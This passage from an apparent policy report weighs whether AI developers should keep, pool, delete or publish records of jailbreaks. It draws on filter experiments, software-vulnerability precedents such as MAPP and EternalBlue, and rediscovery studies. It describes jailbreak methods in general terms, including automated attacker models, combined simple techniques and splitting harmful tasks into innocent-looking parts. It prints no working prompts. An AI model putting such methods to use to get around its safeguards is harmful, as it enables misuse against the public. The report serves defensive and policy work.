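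Companies also disagree about what a filter should block. Ming and colleagues describe six new threats, one of which is misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and Chinese and American companies would probably block different claims on that subject. Companies would disagree less about biological weapons, but one that sells to research laboratories may want to allow questions that a general chatbot should refuse.

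### Harmless requests that filters block

Every filter blocks some harmless requests by mistake, and small error rates add up. Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A filter that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else would stop 997 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If the company added nine more filters, each for another kind of attack and with the same error rate, and they wrongly blocked different requests, it would block almost 100,000 harmless requests a day.

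The company could instead retrain a single filter and hold its error rate steady, as Peng and colleagues did. They found only a slight rise in refusals of harmless requests, but their training data and test came from the same collection of ordinary chats, which they acknowledge probably helped. In practice, the increase in false alarms can be noticeable, as it was when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 began to flag more routine coding.

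Cruder defences can make models refuse so many harmless requests that this cancels out the benefit. In Helm and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmless requests that models answered fell from 73% to 41% after the researchers added the defence they had chosen for those models. On attacks the researchers hadn't used to choose it, the defence reduced harmful answers by about as much as harmless ones, so it had mostly made the models refuse more requests of every kind.

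Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes competing demands on a defence: it has to stop universal jailbreaks, remain practical for ordinary users and adapt to new attacks. A company that adds filters for every jailbreak in a large pool could get better at stopping universal jailbreaks and adapting to new attacks, but make its model less practical for ordinary users. It would do better to start with the jailbreaks that work on its own model.

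Sangfor's system reduces the problem by training on harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. For a new jailbreak method, the harmless half of the training data is written in the same style as the attacks, so the filter can't simply learn to block the style. Between 20 and 30% of the harmless samples are deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones. Developers could share these look-alikes far more freely than jailbreaks, because a leak would help attackers much less. If the pool contained only attacks, each member would have to discover the false alarms on its own.

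### What a test of pooling would need

A model stays exposed until its developer learns of a jailbreak and repairs the flaw. The filter experiments deal almost entirely with the repair. But if Sangfor's times are any guide, a repair can take about a day once a company has good examples, while finding the same flaw independently could take months. A pool could then save time mostly by warning developers earlier, which none of these experiments measured.

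The Frontier Model Forum's reported improvements don't establish how much one developer's jailbreaks help another, but a laboratory test could give better evidence. Researchers could give one filter everything a single developer normally has, including public jailbreaks, its own testers' findings and its own traffic. They could give an identical filter the same material plus other developers' private jailbreaks, each on the date its owner would have shared it. Testers who knew how both filters worked would then attack them for several months, adapting after every fix.

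The researchers would record how many days each system stayed vulnerable to at least one universal jailbreak and how many harmless requests each filter blocked. They would also need to repeat the test with developers of different strength, since companies like SpaceXAI and Anthropic could get very different results from the same pool.

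## What is lost when jailbreak records are deleted

A developer that deletes a jailbreak after fixing it may later want it to test its next model, retrain a filter, compare models over time, investigate past misuse or teach new staff. Some of these uses require the exact prompt, though a written summary would be enough for others.

### Retesting old jailbreaks on new models

Software engineers rerun old tests on each new version of a program to check that fixed bugs haven't come back, a practice called regression testing. AI developers do something similar with jailbreaks. OpenAI tried earlier jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used saved attempts to compare two classifiers. These reports each describe a single test, so outsiders can't tell whether either company reruns its whole collection before every release.

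Developers also test models on public collections of jailbreaks. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI compared the model with two predecessors on an academic jailbreak benchmark, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. GPT-5 did about as well as the older models, but several groups of researchers reportedly jailbroke it. A public benchmark leaves out attacks that people reported in confidence, and developers may have trained on those it includes.

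Old jailbreaks sometimes work on new models. In the clearest case, a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4-Pro. In 2025, Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University had found a technique more than seven months old that still worked on many leading chatbots. SecurityWeek reported that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL model, within days of its release, turned out to have much the same weaknesses as DeepSeek's.

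In all these cases the attack or weakness was already public, so the developers could have tested for it without an archive of their own. There seems to be no documented case of a company deleting a private jailbreak and later needing it. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because companies would have little reason to publicise such a mistake.

An experiment on small models gives a better idea of how much an old collection of jailbreaks is worth. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer repeats pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They took 75 base models, three for each of 25 sets of training data, and gave two copies of each the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They tried each of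 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the 150 resulting models.

| How well jailbreak results carried over to a second model | Same pretraining run, new safety training | New pretraining run on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the prompts that worked on each model | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Best of 91 attack templates was still the best | 67% of pairs | 27% of pairs |
| A prompt that worked at least 90% of the time still did | 75% | 61% |
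| Success rate of the strongest tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | 99% | 93% |

If a company kept only its best jailbreak, that jailbreak would often be unreliable on its next model, but a varied set would retain most of its value. If each reliable prompt has a 61% chance of staying reliable on the new model, a company that keeps one has a 39% chance of being left with none. If it keeps three, the chance falls to about 6% (0.39³), on the optimistic assumption that the prompts succeed or fail independently.

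The largest models in the experiment had only one billion parameters, and no classifiers protected them. No one repaired the models between runs, as a developer would, so old jailbreaks probably carry over less well in practice.

Failed attempts may also be worth keeping. *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that attacks sometimes failed on small models because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions. The same attacks might work on more capable successors.

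### How filters forget old attacks

A neural network trained on new material can lose skills it learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen described this in 1989, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old examples into the new training.

Replay can greatly reduce forgetting. In one test in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a language model's accuracy on an old task fell from 100% to about 5% after it learned a new one. With replay, it fell only to 98%, and the model learned the new task just as well. On a stricter test of its answers, replay preserved only 74%. A small amount of replay may also not be enough. In one test in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a small amount cut the loss from 73 percentage points to 40.

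Those experiments tested general skills, and a jailbreak filter might forget more or less than they suggest. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) studied a closer case, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. They trained defences against nine kinds of injection, one after another. Three existing defences got worse at stopping earlier attacks as they adapted to later ones. The researchers' own method, which used replay, got slightly better.

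It stored only 60 examples and most often replayed the ones the model handled worst. Replaying examples at random instead raised the attack success rate from 3.5% to 16%. A small, well-chosen archive may therefore be enough for training. But with a different training method, the defence rate on earlier attacks fell by an average of 23 percentage points despite replay.

Sangfor, the security company whose filter updates itself, depends even more on old data. Ming and colleagues explain that each update retrains the same base model on examples of every threat so far. If Sangfor deleted those examples, its next filter would have no training on the old attacks. The company also tests each new version against earlier threats and repairs it if its score on any of them drops by more than five points. On the first new threat the system handled, the score was 96.7 out of 100 after the update and 96.2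 five updates later. Ming and colleagues didn't test an update without the old examples, so they can't say how much of this stability comes from keeping them.

Most of the examples Sangfor keeps are variants its system generated. A company with a similar system could delete every original jailbreak and still have thousands of variants on file, many of which might work. To get the full security benefit of deletion, it would have to delete the variants too, and would then lose the material that keeps its filter from forgetting.

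*AdaptiveGuard* found little forgetting on ordinary prompts. Its filter learned ten kinds of jailbreak through training that changes only a small part of the model, and its score on ordinary prompts moved by no more than 0.4%. In a further test, the filter learned all ten in succession and blocked nearly every held-out example. However, the researchers tested each kind only just after the filter had learned it, so the results don't show whether it forgot earlier ones.

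### Comparing models, investigating misuse and training staff

To compare two models fairly, a company needs to test both with the same jailbreaks. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared four leading models and found that the choice of prompt explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model. A company that tested this year's model with new prompts and last year's with old ones could easily mistake a difference between the prompts for a difference between the models.

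In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and measured how much worse the models then did on ordinary tests. Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost under 8%. They concluded that developers shouldn't count on a jailbreak making a strong model less useful to an attacker.

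Comparisons can also reveal changes that nobody announced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A developer that updates a model may not know everything the update changed unless it repeats the same tests.

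Old prompts could also help with investigations. Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak in June and suspects that attackers have used it since March. With the exact prompt, it can search its stored conversations for copies and close variants, identify the accounts that used them and see what the model produced. If another variant appears in October, investigators can compare the two. Developers publish little about how they investigate misuse, so it is unclear how often old prompts have helped. The search would also fail if the developer had already deleted the conversations.

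Training new staff is the weakest reason to keep working jailbreaks. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes testers as usually learning the work by reading earlier studies and then experimenting. Published research has plenty of examples for them to practise on. It doesn't cover which fixes their own company tried or why some failed, but the company can record that in writing without keeping the jailbreaks themselves.

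### What a written summary leaves out

A good summary records how the jailbreak worked, which models it affected, how severe it was and what fixed it. For most uses, such a summary preserves part of the jailbreak's value.

| Use | What a summary allows | What only the working prompt allows |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Building a similar attack | Repeating the same attack |
| Retraining a filter | Generating new examples | Checking that they resemble the original |
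| Comparing models | Reading the old results | Giving a new model the same test |
| Investigating misuse | Looking for a general type of attack | Finding copies and close variants |
| Training staff | Explaining the method and the fix | Demonstrating the attack |

Details that seem unimportant can decide whether a jailbreak works. Many of the prompts that Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested combined a standard attack template with a harmful request. The researchers estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects. The results for particular combinations still matched much more closely between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs. A summary such as "this template is effective" would omit the effect of the particular combination.

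### Fogbank and knowledge that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nobody can build a nuclear weapon from documents alone. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing the work alongside others. In The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists had expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. A future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

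If tacit knowledge disappears when people stop using it, a country could lose some of its ability to make nuclear weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats this loss as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse.

The United States accidentally lost some of the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government decided in 2000 to make the material again to refurbish the warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. But the responsible agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to a government audit reported by Fox News. Engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. Finding a workable method took about another 18 months and cost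 an extra $69 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*.

According to a later account in a Los Alamos journal, part of the difficulty was that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, and modern cleaning removed it. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even careful records might have left it out.

The engineers did succeed in making Fogbank again after years of delay, so the case doesn't show that lost expertise is almost impossible to recover, as is sometimes claimed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the same audit blamed the agency for managing a known risk badly. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to make production a priority.

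An exact copy of a jailbreak prompt preserves every detail, including those whose importance nobody understood. If a company keeps only a summary, it may lose an essential detail, because the person writing the summary records what they think made the attack work. A similar loss occurred with Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, whose original makers didn't know that an impurity was essential to it. The company should also record the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, since the same prompt can succeed under one set of conditions and fail under another.

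The tacit part of jailbreaking is the skill of finding new attacks. A company can't store that skill in an archive, so deleting the archive doesn't remove it. Destroying a prompt is therefore a much smaller obstacle to repeating a jailbreak than the loss of experts and records was to remaking Fogbank.

### Laws that require records and laws that favour deletion

Some developers have promised to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The information they must keep includes an analysis of the cause that covers "the inputs used" and any circumvention of safeguards. If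 a jailbreak contributed to a death or a major cyberattack, a company would find it hard to justify deleting the prompt after the fix, though it might argue that a detailed description was enough.

The code is less strict about keeping records of ordinary testing. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but the code doesn't specifically require them to keep every test prompt.

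California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, conflicts with deletion in a narrower way. Developers must publish certain safety documents and may black out passages to protect public safety or trade secrets. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty would cover a jailbreak prompt only if the company had included it in such a document and blacked it out.

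Lawsuits can override a deletion policy. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, a duty known as a litigation hold. In May 2025, a federal court in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order's general requirement lasted until September. A company that automatically deletes jailbreaks on a fixed date therefore needs a way to suspend deletion.

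Privacy is a better reason to delete conversation logs than to delete jailbreaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. It does not require a developer to destroy a prompt because it is dangerous. A jailbreak found in a user's conversation may contain personal details or be traceable to that user, but the company could usually remove those details and keep the attack. A prompt written by a paid tester may contain no personal data beyond the tester's name.

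### Whether developers could manage without old prompts

*JailMeter* found that published attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. This gives some support to the argument that old prompts can be deleted because they lose their value as models change. But developers had ample opportunity to train against those attacks, unlike one that a single company kept secret. Developers also can't tell from an average decline whether a particular weakness has returned, though they could usually find out in minutes by rerunning a stored prompt, at least if the attack uses a fixed prompt.

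A trained filter may also retain what its developer learned from an old jailbreak. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) explores a version of this, "pseudo-replay", which uses the existing model's own responses in place of stored attacks during retraining. This could reduce the need for an archive, although the study's methods come from research outside language models. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a filter could learn from its own labels. But a filter only classifies the prompts it receives. It can't reproduce an old attack for the developer to test on a new model or a replacement filter.

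Automated testing could replace the old attacks with new ones. The automated attacker in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* starts with insights from published papers and develops its own strategies. Sood and colleagues cite research which found that many new attacks recombine parts of earlier ones, and FAR.AI's testers built their jailbreaks in much the same way. This suggests that a developer with good summaries could recreate many of the prompts it had deleted.

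A developer that deleted its jailbreak records couldn't count on recreating all of the jailbreaks. Sangfor's system twice failed to produce good enough training data for an attack in a language that few people use online, even though it had examples to imitate, because the models that wrote the data were weak in that language. And if an automated attacker finds nothing, the developer can't tell without the original prompt whether the fix has held or the search has missed the weakness.

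As automated testing improves, a developer loses less by deleting an old jailbreak, because testing is more likely to find it again. Attackers can run automated searches too, so deletion also protects the public less. Whether to keep or delete a jailbreak therefore matters most when it is hard to find again, since those jailbreaks are the most dangerous to leave in an archive and the most difficult to replace.

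## Whether shared collections leak and what attackers already have

A stored jailbreak does harm only if it leaks, and even then it does little additional harm if attackers already have something as good. Software companies and governments have kept collections of software flaws for decades, and some of those collections have leaked.

### How Microsoft warns security companies early

The closest precedent for a pool of jailbreaks is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products. Microsoft releases its regular fixes each month, and attackers study them to find the flaws. When Microsoft (2008) announced the programme, attack code sometimes appeared within hours of a release, before many customers had installed the fixes. With early details, the makers of antivirus and similar products can start blocking an attack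 by the time the fix comes out.

Members receive technical details and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a working attack and is roughly equivalent to a jailbreak prompt. According to Microsoft, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement, build their own protections from the material and later report which flaws they covered. They can't sell attack tools. Microsoft gives more advance notice to the companies it trusts more.

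| Tier | Warning before the fix | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that a law or policy obliges to report flaws to others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such obligation |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and deploy protections well |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that help test Microsoft's guidance |

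Members also send information back. Microsoft (2019) said that in six months they contributed 430 vulnerability reports and nearly 158 million threat indicators, such as the addresses of malicious websites.

### One confirmed leak and two suspected ones

In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own work in the code, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. He had given his code to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The Initiative denied leaking anything. The published code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, which suggested that someone in MAPP had leaked it. That May, *MAPP Update* (Wee,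 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. The code came out after the fix, so it posed little risk to customers who updated immediately.

The suspected leak of 2021 would have been far more serious. Microsoft told its most trusted members about flaws in Exchange, its email server software, around 18 February and released fixes on 2 March. In between, hackers broke into tens of thousands of email systems, most of them over one weekend. TechCentral reported that Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies, and SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the hackers' tools resembled code Microsoft had sent to partners the week before. But the attacks had begun in early January, before any member received the warning, so a leak of that warning could explain why they grew so quickly in late February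 but not how they started. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company.

In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software at a hacking contest in Berlin. MAPP members received warnings on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw on 7 July, the day before it released a fix. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) reported that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought it most likely that someone in the programme had used the warnings to build an attack. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributed attacks to two hacking groups that work for the Chinese state. But ProPublica points out that hackers got around the first fix, so some later attacks may have come from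 people who had studied that fix and needed no leak.

MAPP has run for about 18 years. If it had around 80 members throughout, as it did in 2021, its members have a combined 1,440 years of membership. The one confirmed leak gives a rate of about 0.07% per member per year, and including the two suspected leaks raises it to about 0.2%. At those rates, six companies that each kept a jailbreak for five years would have a 2 to 6% chance of at least one leak. If each company had a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance would be 45%.

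A pool of jailbreaks is probably more likely to leak than MAPP's record suggests. Investigators can count only the leaks they notice, and in 2012 they were lucky that the flaw's discoverer recognised his own code. MAPP members also hold each secret for only hours, days or weeks before Microsoft publishes a fix, whereas a pool might keep a prompt for years.

### The limits Microsoft set

In July 2025 Microsoft restricted what it shares with members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) says these countries would include China. The affected members now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code. Windows Central infers that Microsoft had found leaks, but a careful company could impose the same limits on suspicion alone.

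The limits are sensible because a company can't honor a non-disclosure agreement if its government requires it to hand over the secret. A pool of jailbreaks would face the same problem if it admitted developers from countries with such requirements. It could give them a description shortly before publication, as Microsoft does, but that would be little help to a developer whose model was already under attack.

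Microsoft also considered watermarking the code it sends out so that it could trace a leaked copy to the member that received it. A pool could similarly give each developer a slightly different version of a prompt. A thief could rewrite the prompt to hide its origin, but that might break it, since a jailbreak can depend on small details.

### The stolen exploits of 2017

The most damaging leak of this kind on record came from a single holder, the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had found a flaw in how Windows computers share files and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that the NSA kept the tool to itself for five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

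Criminals and governments soon used EternalBlue in attacks of their own. WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, began spreading through EternalBlue on 12 May 2017. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the country's public hospitals and related services, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. Steinberg and colleagues put the losses from WannaCry at about $4 billion and cite a White House estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya.

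In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), the company's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for collecting software flaws instead of reporting them, and compared the theft to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Microsoft had written the faulty software, so it had a reason to shift the blame. But Smith was right that if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it years before the leak.

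The leak was only part of the cause. Microsoft had released a fix for newer versions of Windows in March, reportedly after a tip-off, and England's health service had told its organisations to install it. Every organisation in the service that WannaCry infected either had not installed the fix or was running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which the fix covered.

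A developer that hosts its own model can update its classifier for all users at once, so a leaked jailbreak wouldn't leave thousands of customers exposed on the old version. The closest equivalent to a hospital running unpatched software is a rival developer whose model has the same weakness. If a company fixes its own model without warning others and the prompt then leaks, its rivals' models are exposed, along with any open-weight models on which the prompt works.

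The case is therefore a strong argument against assuming that a collection is safe because only one organization holds it. The NSA was a prime target for foreign spies, but it also had far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company has. The theft shows how much damage one leak can do when the holder has kept everyone else from preparing, though a single case can't show whether separate collections leak more or less often than shared ones.

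### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until somebody else discovers it. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often it happens.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied software flaws that a private group had found and kept secret between 2002 and 2016. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, and about 5.7% became public within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that such a low rate would favour secrecy, because reporting a flaw to the vendor protects few people if outsiders rarely find it.

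*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery for flaws reported in widely used software, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. The first version, published in July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20% within a year, according to Naked Security. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret could account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers used each year. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes, and the revised version lowered the overall rate to 12.7%.

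| Study | Flaws studied | Share that somebody else found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws held by one private group | 0.87% within 90 days; 5.7% within a year; 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | Flaws reported in widely used software | 12.7% overall; 10.8% for Chrome; 21.9% for Android |

The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only when the flaw became public. If a foreign spy agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret, that rediscovery wouldn't appear in their data, so 5.7% is more of a minimum than an estimate. Herr and colleagues looked at software that many people were searching at the same time, often for rewards and with similar tools. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

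The flaws probably differed too. A private group that wants to use a flaw for years has good reason to choose one that others are unlikely to notice, whereas public reports include many that are easier to find. Ablon also stressed in a joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017), that the rate depends heavily on the period chosen. In the RAND data, it can be under 1% or as high as 40%.

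### Whether jailbreaks are easier to rediscover

Neither rate applies directly to jailbreaks. A developer with a bounty programme could calculate a comparable rate by recording how often a new report describes a jailbreak it already knows about. The records would need to distinguish the exact prompt from the method, since two testers could use the same method in prompts that share no sentences.

Even a reliable rate would answer only part of the question, because an attacker can use any jailbreak that unlocks the same help as the one a developer has on file. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of simple techniques were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who tried 50 such combinations at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one for Grok (1 − 0.937⁵⁰) and a 60% chance for Gemini (1 − 0.982⁵⁰), so keeping one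 particular Grok jailbreak secret would protect almost nobody.

None of the combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so secrecy is worth much more for models like those.

Keeping jailbreaks secret becomes less valuable as automated search for new ones improves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes an attack in which one language model writes and revises jailbreak prompts for another. It took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a prompt that worked. The models involved were older and much weaker, so these figures are weak evidence of what it would cost to attack the best-defended models in 2026. But if similar methods become cheap against today's leading models, an attacker could generate a new jailbreak more easily than steal one from a collection.

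### What happens when a flaw becomes public

Publishing a flaw can be dangerous even when some attackers already have it. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, used download records from 11 million computers to look for attacks that exploited flaws before they were disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

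Before a flaw is disclosed, a few attackers can use it sparingly against chosen targets, partly because heavy use would reveal it. After disclosure, everyone else can copy it, and attackers no longer have a reason to limit its use. The figure of 100,000 is the top of the range and comes from computers whose owners had to install fixes themselves. For a jailbreak, the rise in use would probably be shorter at a developer that can update its classifiers within days, but it could last much longer on an open-weight model.

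"Attackers already have it" is a weak excuse for handling a collection of jailbreaks carelessly. One criminal group may have a prompt that thousands of less skilled people would use if they had it. A leak to social media could therefore change much more than a leak to another spy agency, which might change very little.

### What anyone can already download

Many jailbreaks are already public. JailbreakChat, a website that the student Alex Albert started in 2023, let visitors post prompts and vote for the best ones. The site has since closed, but its prompts remain in research datasets. Robey used ten of the most popular prompts in his tests.

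Researchers have built more systematic collections. JailbreakBench is an open benchmark with 100 harmful requests in ten categories and the prompts researchers have used to get models to answer them. A developer can run the same prompts against each of its models, and outsiders can check its results.

Other jailbreaks appear on social media. The best-known person posting them, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, has built a large following by publishing jailbreaks of new models soon after release. In July 2026, however, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but chose not to publish it. This suggests that even committed supporters of publication consider some jailbreaks too dangerous to post, although outsiders can't fully test Pliny's claim without the prompt.

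A thief would gain little from stealing jailbreaks that are already in public collections. If a pool held many public prompts and a few private ones, nearly all the added risk would come from the private ones, so its operators could store those separately and guard only them closely.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication argue that keeping attacks secret makes for bad science. If a company reports that its model withstood 98% of a private set of attacks, outsiders can't tell whether the attacks were any good or try them on other models. According to a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a leading machine-learning conference, commercial models have become more closed, which makes it harder to evaluate them and to follow scientific progress.

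Publication also pressures companies that ignore private reports. In 2011, after Microsoft had at first dismissed his warnings, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz to prove that attackers could retrieve passwords from a Windows computer's memory. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Russian agents later forced Delpy to give them the code, and he then put it online so that defenders could study it too.

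Both sides can cite Mimikatz as evidence. Its publication helped security teams build protections, and by then keeping the code private would not have kept it from Russia. But Mimikatz also became a standard tool for hackers who might never have written it themselves. NotPetya's makers combined it with EternalBlue so that their program could spread even to computers that already had Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue.

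Researchers sometimes publish out of frustration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent disclosure of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or go back on their commitments. The possibility of publication can give a company a reason to act even if the researcher never publishes. An agreement that requires permanent silence removes that pressure.

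One argument against publishing a jailbreak, for example on social media, is that attackers get it at the same time as the developers whose models it works on. Attackers can copy the prompt immediately, while developers still have to write and test a fix. If the weakness can't be fixed quickly, attackers could have weeks to exploit it.

The research benefits of another published jailbreak may also be small. The ICLR post argues that most new jailbreak papers only raise the success rate of a known type of attack, and that researchers still test defences with an early automated attack rather than its slightly better successors. It recommends publishing work that reveals a new kind of weakness. It also gives the opposing view that even minor papers train people who may later make larger discoveries.

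Skilled attackers would most like to read about new kinds of weakness. Researchers can reduce this problem by delaying publication and publishing only part of their findings, as Transluce's policy allows. Other scientists would then have to trust part of the result or ask for access to the prompts, but they would lose much more if the researchers published nothing.

The case for publication is stronger for old prompts and weakly defended models. Attackers can easily find equivalents, and a developer that has left a known weakness open for months has had time to fix it privately. Publishing a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model before a fix is hard to justify unless the developer has refused to respond and attackers are already using the jailbreak.

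### Where criminals and armed groups get their jailbreaks

Companies' reports of misuse describe attackers who copied public jailbreaks, paid others for access or devised their own methods. These reports cover only attackers the companies caught, so they probably miss the most careful ones.

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that a few attackers had pasted jailbreaks from the internet into Gemini, with small changes at the end to request malicious code. Gemini refused. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over publication, since attackers do copy public jailbreaks, but a developer can block the ones it knows about.

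Other attackers pay for jailbreaks that someone else built. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139. According to the company, members used stolen login details to get into customers' AI accounts, built tools to get around the safeguards, and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. The buyers didn't need to know how the jailbreak worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned of a similar market, in which researchers might sell jailbreaks to criminals if they have no well-paid legitimate way to report them.

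More capable groups can devise their own jailbreaks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers lied to the model about who they were and why they wanted its help, and split the work into tasks that each looked innocent. A determined group could come up with these methods without seeing anyone's private collection of jailbreaks.

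The evidence about armed groups is less direct. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, and some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. That makes the training more worrying, but it doesn't show where the group's jailbreaks came from or whether they would work on a model with strong safeguards against weapons requests.

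Attackers can also use AI without jailbreaking a commercial model. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a criminal group that began attacking financial companies in October 2026 with ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In general, criminals can run such tools on an open-weight model after removing its trained refusals. A stolen jailbreak helps them only if the commercial model is enough better to justify the risk that its developer will notice them.

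In the Google, Microsoft and Anthropic cases, the companies didn't trace the jailbreak to a theft from a developer's or tester's private collection. The attackers may not have needed a stolen prompt, because public prompts, paid services and simple deception were available. So for cyberattacks and sexual images, a leak would mostly add to what attackers can already get. There is much less evidence that this is true for biological weapons. The best-defended companies have put most of their effort into preventing that misuse, and an attacker who failed with public methods might have no good substitute for a stolen prompt.

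## What CVE, CERT/CC and the ISACs show

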